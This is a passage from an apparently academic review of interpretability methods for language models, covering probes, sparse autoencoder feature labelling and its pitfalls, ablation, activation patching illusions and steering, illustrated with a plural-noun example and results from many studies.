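The paper's subtitle says that representations "become readable before they become causal", but the results show only that they became readable very early. At the end of training, the probe's direction still had no detectable effect in any of the six models, so the study found no later point at which it became causal. The study might have missed small effects. The largest effect it measured was 0.016 on Xun's scale, while a random direction typically had an effect of about 0.03 in the two largest models. Repeating the study with two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave weaker evidence for the same result.

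The failure to steer also doesn't show that the models ignored the variable. A probe is trained to separate two sets of activations, and the direction that does this best may not be the one that later layers respond to. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) took a probe that distinguishes true from false statements, broke its direction down into sparse autoencoder features, and removed different groups of them. The features closest to the probe's direction were not reliably the ones that affected the model's behaviour. The paper identified considerably more of the features that did by also considering how active each one was, but distinguishing them from features that only the probe relied on still required an intervention.

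## What a labelled feature shows

Researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features only after training it, whereas they choose a probe's target beforehand. A name like "plural nouns" summarizes the inputs someone saw the feature respond to, so its value as evidence depends on which inputs they examined.

### How a feature gets its name

A person or a language model first describes the passages on which a feature is most active. That description still needs testing, so a separate language model, given only the description, predicts the feature's activity on other passages. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the description's score.

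*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys the ways of scoring a description. In the oldest, simulation, the second model predicts the feature's activation at every word, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI researchers introduced this method in 2023 and applied it to the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

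Detection is an easier test because the second model only has to predict whether a passage activates the feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. They then tested the description on 100 passages, 50 that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. Predictions based on descriptions of an ordinary autoencoder's features were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

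Labelling a feature from the passages that activate it most is like arguing about Mundari from *buru* and *jom*. The passages are ranked by activation, so nobody picks them to support a theory, but whoever writes the label still sees only the strongest cases. A label that fits all of them may not fit the weaker ones, and a feature labelled "plural nouns" may be inactive on many plural nouns. Evans and Osada checked how typical the famous Mundari words were by counting through a dictionary, and researchers can make a similar count for a feature.

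### Precision and recall

Suppose that a feature's top 20 examples are all plural nouns, so it gets the label "plural noun". A researcher then tests it on 2,000 nouns, half of them plural, with these invented results:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1,000 plural nouns | 600 | 400 |
| 1,000 singular nouns | 50 | 950 |

Precision is the share of active cases that are plural, 600 ÷ 650, or 92%. Recall is the share of plural nouns on which the feature is active, 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%. The top 20 examples gave some indication of precision but none of recall, because they could not include the 400 plurals on which the feature was inactive.

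Precision also depends on how common plurals are. If only one in five of 1,000 nouns is plural, the feature activates on 120 of the 200 plurals and 40 of the 800 singulars. Precision is then 120 ÷ 160, or 75%, although the feature hasn't changed.

Detection scores can hide low recall, especially for rare concepts. A feature labelled "lying" might be active on 60% of passages about lying and on nothing else. If 100 of 10,000 passages are about lying, the feature is inactive on 9,940, including 40 that are about lying. A random sample of 50 inactive passages would contain 0.2 of these missed cases on average. The label would therefore get a nearly perfect score, even though a monitor that relied on the feature would miss 40% of the passages about lying.

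Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked directly for cases that features miss. They had language models write new texts with the same properties as a feature's activating examples, then checked whether the new texts activated it. Many features that seemed easy to interpret often stayed inactive, even though human judges confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Across seven types of autoencoder, average sensitivity (how often features activated on such texts) fell as the dictionaries got larger.

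### Splitting and absorption

A feature may miss cases because other features cover them. In splitting, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several features, such as "algebra" and "geometry" instead of "mathematics". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied splitting in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using features for a word's first letter, which is always known. One autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b had separate features for words starting with "l" and with "L". Solinsky and Pakhomov suspected that splitting had also produced some of Pythia-70m's separate plural features.

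Splitting is fairly easy to detect. Researchers train one probe on the best single feature and another on the best two. If the second probe does much better, the two features probably share the concept.

Absorption is easier to miss. Chanin and colleagues found a feature that was active on most words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the invented plural feature. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and a linear probe classified it as starting with S.

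The missing information was in a feature for the word "short" itself. Its direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", but the feature was so strongly active that it added about as much of the S direction as the main feature normally did. Removing the feature had a large effect on the model's answer about the first letter, but had little effect once Chanin and colleagues had taken the S component out of its direction.

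The sparsity penalty encourages this arrangement. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Since "short" has both properties, its activation is s + t. With one feature for each direction, two entries of z equal 1, and a penalty on their sum is 2λ. If the dictionary contains the combined direction (s + t)/√2 instead of t, a single entry of √2 reproduces the same activation with a penalty of 1.41λ. Both solutions reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the second, in which the S feature is inactive on "short".

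Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. The autoencoder recovered all the underlying features when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, it merged their directions in this way. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

Plural nouns could have the same problem. "Children" is always plural, so a feature for that word could absorb the plural direction and leave the general plural feature inactive on it. The 400 missed plurals in the invented example would then be evidence more about the autoencoder than about the model. A linear probe can help test for this. If it classifies the 400 nouns correctly, the information is in the activations and the feature is a poor detector of it. In the first-letter study, no autoencoder's features did as well as the probes.

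### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores show that an autoencoder has found the features a model actually uses. They began with artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on the result, giving each a dictionary of the correct size and the correct number of active features. They measured reconstruction by

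explained variance = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

In the more realistic version, some features occurred much more often than others. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest entries for each activation, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none, though they still explained about 67% of the variance.

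So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. Unlike real features, the artificial ones occurred independently, and Korznikov and colleagues expect correlations to make recovery harder. The results are probably more worrying for a concept like deception than for plural, since plural nouns are very common.

For real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

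- **Frozen decoder.** The directions in the dictionary are random and never change. Training adjusts only what activates each feature.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can change but must stay near their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- **Frozen encoder.** The pattern that activates each feature is random. Training adjusts only the feature's threshold and its direction in the dictionary.

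These are the main results for one kind of autoencoder on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2b:

| Measure | Fully trained | Best handicapped version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 (soft-frozen decoder) |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 (soft-frozen decoder) |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 (frozen decoder) |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 (soft-frozen decoder) |

The interpretability metric is the detection score for the features' descriptions. Sparse probing measures how accurately the best single feature predicts a concept such as a text's sentiment or language. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

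The table slightly overstates how well the handicapped versions did, because no single version achieved all four scores. The frozen decoder scored only 0.55 on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder scored only 0.66 on sparse probing. In tests with two models and several layers, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Still, most of the gaps are small enough that a good score alone is poor evidence of successful training.

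It is also misleading to think of all the handicapped features as random. A label describes what activates a feature, and in two of the three versions training could adjust that freely. Even the soft-frozen directions had considerable freedom. If r is a direction's random starting point, training can change it to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. If u is close to a real feature, d has a similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. Two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2b's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder may therefore have scored well on interpretability because it learned something real.

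The frozen encoder is a fairer test of labels because its features really do respond to random patterns. Only about 30% of them had descriptions that scored above 0.7, so the fully trained autoencoder was clearly better. But that is still a lot of plausible labels for such features.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs". But they also suggest that TopK's success on artificial data was an artefact, because its handicapped versions also did well on real activations. This doesn't follow, because if the standard measures can't show that an autoencoder has found the true features, they can't show that TopK has failed to find them either.

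### Labels from untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of several sizes and on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. Another language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels.

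The scores for trained and random models were often similar, especially for the largest models. In Pythia-70m, the random versions scored noticeably lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model random noise in place of each word, so that "keys" looked different every time it occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance.

This control suggests why random models do so well. Even with random weights, a model's activation at "keys" depends on the word "keys", and an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. The label "the word 'keys'" would be correct and score highly, just as a probe can get random labels right by recognizing words. Heap and colleagues found that features in random models mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer. In trained models, features tended to respond to more words in later layers, but the label scores didn't reflect this difference.

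A high score for "plural nouns" is therefore more impressive if the feature is active on many unrelated words, because a model with random weights is unlikely to treat "keys" and "women" alike. Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare autoencoder results with those from a random model, though they don't deny that autoencoders can find things a model has learned.

### Searching thousands of features

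Somebody looking for a plural feature may test every feature in the dictionary. Suppose the dictionary has 32,768 features, none of them related to grammatical number, and the test wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated features. About 1,638 would pass, and the best of them might look convincing.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a statistical method called knockoffs to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted features that are false. Applied to plurals, it would work like this:

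1. For every real feature, generate a fake one. The fakes imitate the averages and correlations of the real features, but the procedure that generates them doesn't use the singular and plural labels.
2. Train one linear probe on the real and fake features together. It gives real feature j a weight β and its fake a weight β̃.
3. Calculate W = |β| − |β̃| for each pair. A large positive value means that the real feature was much more useful than its fake.
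4. Find the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and accept the features with W ≥ t. Here q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate.

If a feature adds no information about number beyond what the other features provide, it is as likely to score lower than its fake as higher. The count of features that score at least t lower than their fakes therefore estimates how many score at least t higher by luck.

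Enkhbayar tested the method on the sentiment of film reviews, using the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70m. With q set to 10%, the method accepted 129 features. By the formula, at most 11 features can have lost to their fakes by at least the winning margin required for acceptance.

The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so it doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. If two features carry the same information, for example, neither adds much once the probe has the other, so the method may reject both. The 10% guarantee also requires fakes that imitate the real features accurately. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although features in a sparse autoencoder are often exactly zero.

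A simpler precaution is to search for features using half of the nouns and report results only for the other half. This doesn't guarantee any particular false discovery rate, but a feature that did well by luck in the search will probably do worse on the new nouns. Neither method checks whether the label is right. A feature that responds to words ending in "-s" really does correlate with plural nouns, but "plural nouns" is the wrong label for it.

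### Features that share a label

*Sparse Feature Circuits* labelled hundreds of features in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b by hand. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 of them and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The labellers' notes show that these 101 features weren't all alike. Some were active in algebra or scientific writing, and one, marked "not sure if spurious", responded mainly to nouns in prepositional phrases.

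Identifying one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. McCann calculates that 2.85 bits of uncertainty remain on average once the label has been read, as much as in a choice between about seven features.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical dictionary. The most common labels mostly concern grammatical number, presumably because the project studied subject-verb agreement. McCann also acknowledges that several layers may each contain a feature for the same concept because the model carries the information forward, in which case a shared label is harmless.

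The usual scores don't show whether a label fits only one feature. "Plural nouns" might predict when one feature activates with 95% accuracy and do just as well for 100 others. If someone then reports that a model uses "the plural noun feature", readers can't tell from the label which feature that is, or whether the others do the same thing.

McCann proposes dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it, which would reduce 0.95 to about 0.009. This penalizes a label even when it is true, and anyone could avoid the penalty by changing a word. It is better to test, as McCann also proposes, whether the label distinguishes a feature from the features most similar to it.

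For example, to compare Pythia-70m's plural features for people and for objects, a researcher could choose a text with "workers" that activates only the first feature, and one with "screws" that activates only the second. The researcher then shows a language model the first feature's label and asks which text is more likely to activate that feature. The model can only guess if the label is "plural nouns", but it should nearly always be right if the label is "plural nouns for people". McCann hasn't yet tried this on real features.

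In this test, "screws" is a hard negative, an example that resembles the positive ones but shouldn't activate the feature. Each hard negative can rule out a different mistake. If the feature is inactive on "worker", it isn't just a feature for people. "Bus" and "runs" test whether it responds to a final "-s", and "furniture" tests whether it responds to any mention of several things. Random negatives like "of" and "quickly" rule out hardly any of these mistakes, so a label can score well on them and still be wrong.

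### Grading the evidence

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for four kinds of claim about features:

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Selected examples that activate it | Correct predictions for new positive and negative examples | Tests with hard negatives, counterexamples and similar features |
| The feature predicts a property | A correlation in the data used to find it | Success on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Success in other settings, with fair comparisons and checks for confounding |
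| The feature has a role in the model's computation | Changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Further controls and tests of other possible pathways |
| The feature is useful for controlling the model | A few successful examples | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Fair comparisons and tests of whether the effect is robust and lasting |

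For the invented plural feature, the top 20 examples are weak evidence that the label fits. The test on 2,000 nouns is moderate evidence, and tests with words like "bus" and "furniture" could be stronger. Each grade applies to only one claim, so even the best evidence that the label fits doesn't establish that the model uses the feature.

The standard in the first row could be stricter. A label might distinguish a feature from all similar ones even if the feature is active on only 60% of the nouns the label describes. Anyone who claims to have found a model's general plural feature should therefore also report the feature's recall across the vocabulary.

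### Using features for discovery

The strongest argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-made probe when researchers already know the target concept, such as grammatical number. They find autoencoders more attractive when a reusable set of detailed features helps with exploring a model or asking many different questions about it.

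Even for grammatical number, features led Solinsky and Pakhomov to an idea they hadn't expected, that the model marks only the plural. It doesn't depend on every label being accurate, because other researchers can test it on new nouns and with other methods.

Absorption might also be useful for discovery. The "short" feature is active on one word, but its direction also contains "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for such mismatches between what activates a feature and what its direction contains, because they may reveal which concepts in a model are special cases of others.

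## What ablation, patching and steering show

If an experimenter edits an activation and leaves the text alone, any change in the output must come from the edit. Neither a probe nor a label offers that assurance. But ablation, patching and steering are different edits, and each supports a different statement. Here is what they could show about a plural direction:

| Intervention | Typical result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
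|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Without the direction, the model often writes "is" after "the keys" | In these sentences, the verb depended on something in that direction | Whether that something was number |
| Patching | With the value from "the keys", the model writes "are" after "the key" | That value is enough to change the verb | Whether the model normally chooses verbs this way |
| Steering | The more of the direction one adds, the likelier "are" becomes | An experimenter can control the verb from here | Whether the model ever produces or uses such a value |

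### Removing what a probe has found

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the probe into an intervention. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted its direction from every activation, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. If a probe has weights θ, one deletion is

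h′ = h − (θ · h ÷ ‖θ‖²) θ

so that h′ scores zero in the direction θ. The model then continues from the edited activation. If its predictions get worse, it was relying on something in the deleted directions.

They tried this on BERT, just before it predicts a word. Without any edit, it got 94% of words right.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right after removal | Words right after removing random directions |
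|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing 264 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while removing the 264 that carried broad parts of speech lowered it by 32. BERT therefore depended on those particular directions. A probe could also find phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing the directions that carried them did not lower BERT's accuracy.

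The first row shows why even a fall of 87 points needs a random comparison. Removing the same number of random directions accounts for 82 of those points, because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions.

The result for phrase boundaries applies only to tests in which BERT could see the word it was predicting, which is why it did so well. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, BERT got 57.7% right, and removing the directions for phrase ends lowered its accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for random directions. So BERT may use phrase ends slightly when it has to work out a word from its context.

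Removing a property also removes whatever correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels as an extra input and retrained the last step. When the removed property was detailed part of speech, accuracy recovered from 12.3% to 92.7%, so losing that property could account for nearly all the damage. When it was grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the edit had removed other information too.

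Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues applied the same method to subject-verb agreement in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022). They removed information about number from BERT's activations and measured how often it still ranked the correct verb form above the incorrect one. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review, reports that agreement got worse as more of this information was lost, and describes this as strong evidence that BERT relies on it.

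Experiments on BERT found that it represents grammatical number separately for nouns and verbs. The directions that mark "keys" as plural are not the ones that mark "are", so "plural noun" is a safer name for the first set than "plural". The information passes from noun to verb between the third and eighth layers, mostly through other words in the sentence. Ablating it at the noun in the last few layers would probably be too late to affect the verb, and might lead researchers to conclude wrongly that BERT never used it.

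Researchers can also replace information with its opposite instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) used sentences like "The skater that the officers love is happy". A model that lost track of the clause might make the verb agree with "officers". The study edited the information about the clause in BERT's activation at the verb, then compared the probabilities of "is" and "are". According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, the results suggest that BERT uses this information as English grammar requires. An edit that should make one verb form more likely is a better test than a deletion, because random damage is unlikely to produce the predicted change.

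### When a used feature looks unnecessary

Suppose two parts of a model each add 1 to a score for "are", and the model writes "are" whenever the total is above zero. Removing either part leaves a total of 1, so the model still writes "are". A researcher who ablates them one at a time will conclude that neither is necessary, although the model uses both.

Measuring the score instead of the verb would reveal the fall from 2 to 1. But this can also fail, because some models have backup components that become active only when another component stops working. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) mentions earlier research in which such backups hid the effect of an ablation.

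*From Correlation to Cause* reports what looks like a clear case of redundancy. It tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that has occurred only once. For each of 16 names, a sparse autoencoder had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the answer. Ablating one of these features when its name was the answer reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.67 on average, from about 3.8 on a log-odds scale. It had almost no effect on other prompts. The model was still right 98% of the time with 15 features ablated together, and the paper concludes that the model has redundant pathways.

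The experiment doesn't quite establish this. The ten most selective features represent ten different names, so at most one represents the right answer in any given prompt. If ablating a feature reduces performance by 0.67 on prompts with its own name and has no effect on others, ablating all ten should reduce performance by 10/16 × 0.67, or 0.42, on average. The actual reduction was 0.39. So for any one prompt, ablating ten features had about the same effect as ablating one. A proper test of redundancy would ablate several features that represent the same name.

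### A patch that opens a new route

Patching can fail in the opposite way, by making an unused direction look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied patches along a single direction. Let h_A be the activation for one text, h_B the activation for another, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activation is

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

This gives h_B the same score as h_A in the direction v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

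Consider a part of a model whose activation has only two coordinates. Coordinate 1 is 1 after a plural noun and −1 after a singular one, but nothing later in the model depends on it. Coordinate 2 would strongly favour "are", but it is always 0. The model really chooses its verb by another route, which contributes r = 1 after a plural and r = −1 after a singular. The score for "are" is

score = 2 × coordinate 2 + r

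which is 1 after a plural and −1 after a singular. A researcher now patches the two-coordinate part along v = (1, 1)/√2, from the plural activation (1, 0) into the singular activation (−1, 0).

1. The plural activation scores 1/√2 in the direction v and the singular one −1/√2, a difference of √2.
2. The patch therefore adds √2 × v, which is (1, 1).
3. The result is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

Coordinate 2 is now 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1, exactly as it would be after a plural. This makes the direction look like a perfect plural feature, even though coordinate 2 never varies when the model runs normally and r, which the model does use, is still −1. The patch took the noun's number from a coordinate that doesn't affect the verb and put it into one that normally carries no information.

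Ablation doesn't reveal the mistake. Removing the direction v changes the plural activation to (0.5, −0.5) and the singular one to (−0.5, 0.5), which makes the score 0 in both cases. The model can then no longer select the correct verb, so both of the researcher's tests support the same wrong conclusion.

Patching the whole activation exposes it. Replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) leaves coordinate 2 at 0 and the score at −1. Patching along either coordinate alone also has no effect.

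An ordinary probe would be unlikely to choose this v, because coordinate 2 never varies and so can't help predict number. Methods that search for the direction that changes the output most are more likely to choose a direction like this, because including a dormant direction makes the effect larger.

Makelov and colleagues used such a method on GPT-2 small, with the same kind of sentence about two names. They looked for a direction that encodes the order of the names, which helps the model pick the right one. They searched in a feed-forward layer, which processes each word position separately, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The feed-forward layer has 3,072 units but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations cannot affect the rest of the model. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's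 preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% means the preference is gone, and a larger one means it has reversed.

| Patch | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---:|---:|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect came from the "disconnected" part of the direction, which can't influence anything by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers could even find an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which had learned nothing about names. In the residual stream, the disconnected part is the part ignored by the three attention heads that mainly produce the answer. The direction there passed the same checks, so patching along a direction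 can work well.

The problem also affects claims about where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues found single directions that made a larger GPT-2 give false answers, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. Editing a layer can therefore change a fact even if the model doesn't store the fact in that layer.

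### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method in question, object to the name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion can also reject a genuine direction.

Their argument uses a small network equivalent to the example above, with r as a third coordinate. Patching r alone changes the score from −1 to 1, and both sides agree that the network uses r. The test removes from r's direction, (0, 0, 1), everything that has no effect on the score. The score depends on the combination (0, 2, 1), and most of r's direction is at right angles to that, so only (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains. A patch along this remainder changes the score only from −1 to −0.6, a fifth of the full effect, so r's direction fails the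 test even though the network uses it.

Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the labels in such a small network are arbitrary, because one can rotate the coordinates and exchange their roles. In GPT-2, however, the main signal bypasses the feed-forward layer, so no rotation inside the layer can mix the two. Patching the whole layer is also a check that doesn't depend on the disputed test. It leaves only the possibility that the layer contains two representations of the same information that normally cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair.

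Wu and colleagues also think the effect in GPT-2 is too small to be interesting. The patches in feed-forward layers made the model choose the wrong name at most 4.2% of the time, on a task where it is normally right 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a decision, and that three components with effects of this size would reverse it.

Nobody disputes that patching along the direction changes the output, but there is disagreement about whether a direction that transmits a signal only when somebody edits it should count as part of the model's representation. Wu and colleagues regard such a direction as a fact about the network that interpretability methods should discover. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe everything the network could do. But the claim that a model uses a plural feature to choose verbs is about its ordinary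 operation, and it is evidence against that claim if the direction transmits no signal without an edit.

Yao and colleagues' patch in Pythia-1b is less likely to have this problem, because they exchanged whole neurons and a whole attention head instead of a direction running across them, and because ablating the same components also damaged agreement. The patch could still mislead if it included two neurons whose effects normally cancel. Moving an activation into an entirely different prompt would be a further test.

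### Editing a feature and nothing else

Interventions on sparse autoencoder features have an additional problem. The autoencoder rewrites an activation as b + Dz and leaves an error e, so that

h = b + Dz + e

To ablate a plural feature, a researcher sets its entry in z to zero, which gives a new list z′. Replacing h with b + Dz′ would also delete e, which contains everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

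Suppose a model's agreement gap is 3.5. It falls to 2.6 when a researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, b + Dz, without changing any feature, and to 1.9 when the researcher also turns off the plural feature. Anyone who compares only 3.5 with 1.9 will attribute the whole drop of 1.6 to the feature, although 0.9 of it came from the imperfect reconstruction.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an edit that avoids this:

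h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

The edit adds only the difference made by changing the feature from z to z′, and leaves e unchanged. If z′ equals z, the activation doesn't change, so any effect of this "null edit" must come from a mistake in the experiment.

Keeping the error makes a positive result easier to interpret but a negative one harder. If the autoencoder captured only part of the information about number, the rest is still in e, where the model can use it. The model can also still use this information if another feature has absorbed the plural direction, as the feature for "short" absorbed "starts with S". So if ablating the plural feature has no effect, that doesn't show that the model can do without information about number.

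A large enough change to an activation is likely to disturb the output, whatever the direction of the change. Researchers therefore need to compare their edit with random edits of the same size, measured by the length of h′ − h. Elazar and colleagues matched the number of directions they removed, which is a weaker control because the directions a probe selects may account for more of an activation than random ones do, so removing them may change it more.

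Random edits test whether an edit's size alone explains its effect. To test whether the edit is specific to grammatical number, researchers also have to measure things that should stay the same. An edit that turns "the key is" into "the key are" shouldn't change the tense or make the model worse at unrelated text. The name features in GPT-2 did well by this standard, since ablating one had almost no effect on prompts with other names. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that failing such a test weakens the claim that an edit is specific, but not the evidence that it affects the target.

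None of these precautions ensures that the edited activation is one the model could reach by itself, which is a particular problem for steering.

### What a steering result measures

A large steering effect may depend as much on the prompt as on the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalysed a study that amplified a set of sentiment features in Gemma-2-2b to help it classify reviews as positive or negative. Amplifying the same features raised the model's score from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another, where the model had much less room to improve.

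*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) calls a direction found by steering a "control handle". A direction that makes a model more polite may also affect formality or agreeableness, and other directions may work equally well. The handle may be enough for someone who only wants a more polite model. Showing that the model represents politeness along that direction would require further evidence, such as evidence that the direction works on other kinds of text and that its effects combine predictably with the rest of the computation. The same applies to steering with emotion vectors.

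### The most selective features

Researchers often choose features to study by how selective they are. *From Correlation to Cause* compared selectivity with the effect of ablation for ten of the name features in GPT-2. It measured selectivity as a feature's average activation when its name was the right answer, divided by its average activation when that name was the wrong answer.

| Feature for | Selectivity ratio | Loss from ablation |
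|---|---:|---:|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The two most selective features had the smallest effects, and across all ten the correlation between selectivity and effect size was −0.56. With only ten features, that could easily arise by chance. The ratios are also unstable, because a feature that is barely active for the wrong answer gets a huge ratio however active it is for the right one. The table is still a good reason not to substitute selectivity for an intervention, since someone who picked the most selective feature would have picked one of those with the least effect.

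On reworded prompts, the features were nearly as active as before, but ablating them had less than half the effect, 0.42 instead of 0.89. For Sid's feature, the effect fell from 0.85 to 0.08, so experimenters could no longer have used it to change the answer, although a monitor could still have relied on it to detect the name.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, looked for a similar division within a model. They trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, then traced which features contributed to each probe's score and which contributed to the next word. (Their features came from transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that imitate what a feed-forward layer computes.) A model may, for instance, read a toxic quotation in a report about harassment and continue with a harmless word like "removed". They then ablated different groups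 of features. These are results for Gemma-2-2b:

| Features ablated | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Traced only to the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Traced only to the next word | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Traced to both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and generating text use separate circuits. But the way they selected features made the apparent clean separation in the second and third rows likely. They had sorted the features by whether each contributed to the probe or to the next word, so removing each group should mainly affect what it contributed to.

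As the last row shows, removing the shared features lowered both scores more than removing the features traced only to the probe, and it often changed the next word as well. The truthfulness score depended almost entirely on shared features. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features traced only to the truthfulness probe did not change the probe's score. So some of the features that make a concept readable have no effect on the next word, but "separate circuits" overstates the division. A model might also use the toxicity of a quotation several words later, which a test of the next word would miss.

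### How strong a claim the evidence allows

Joshi and colleagues organize these distinctions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung hierarchy. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

1. **Association.** Some activations predict refusal. This shows that refusal is decodable, but not that the model computes it there.
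2. **Intervention.** Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. This doesn't show that they are *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will extend to new kinds of prompt.
3. **Counterfactual.** The model complied with a particular harmful request, and a particular change to its activations would have made it refuse.

By this standard, a successful patch shows that an edit is sufficient to change the behaviour on average. The claim that the patched component is *necessary* belongs on the third rung, because it means the model would have behaved differently without that component. Calling the component *the* mechanism further implies that no other component could do the same.

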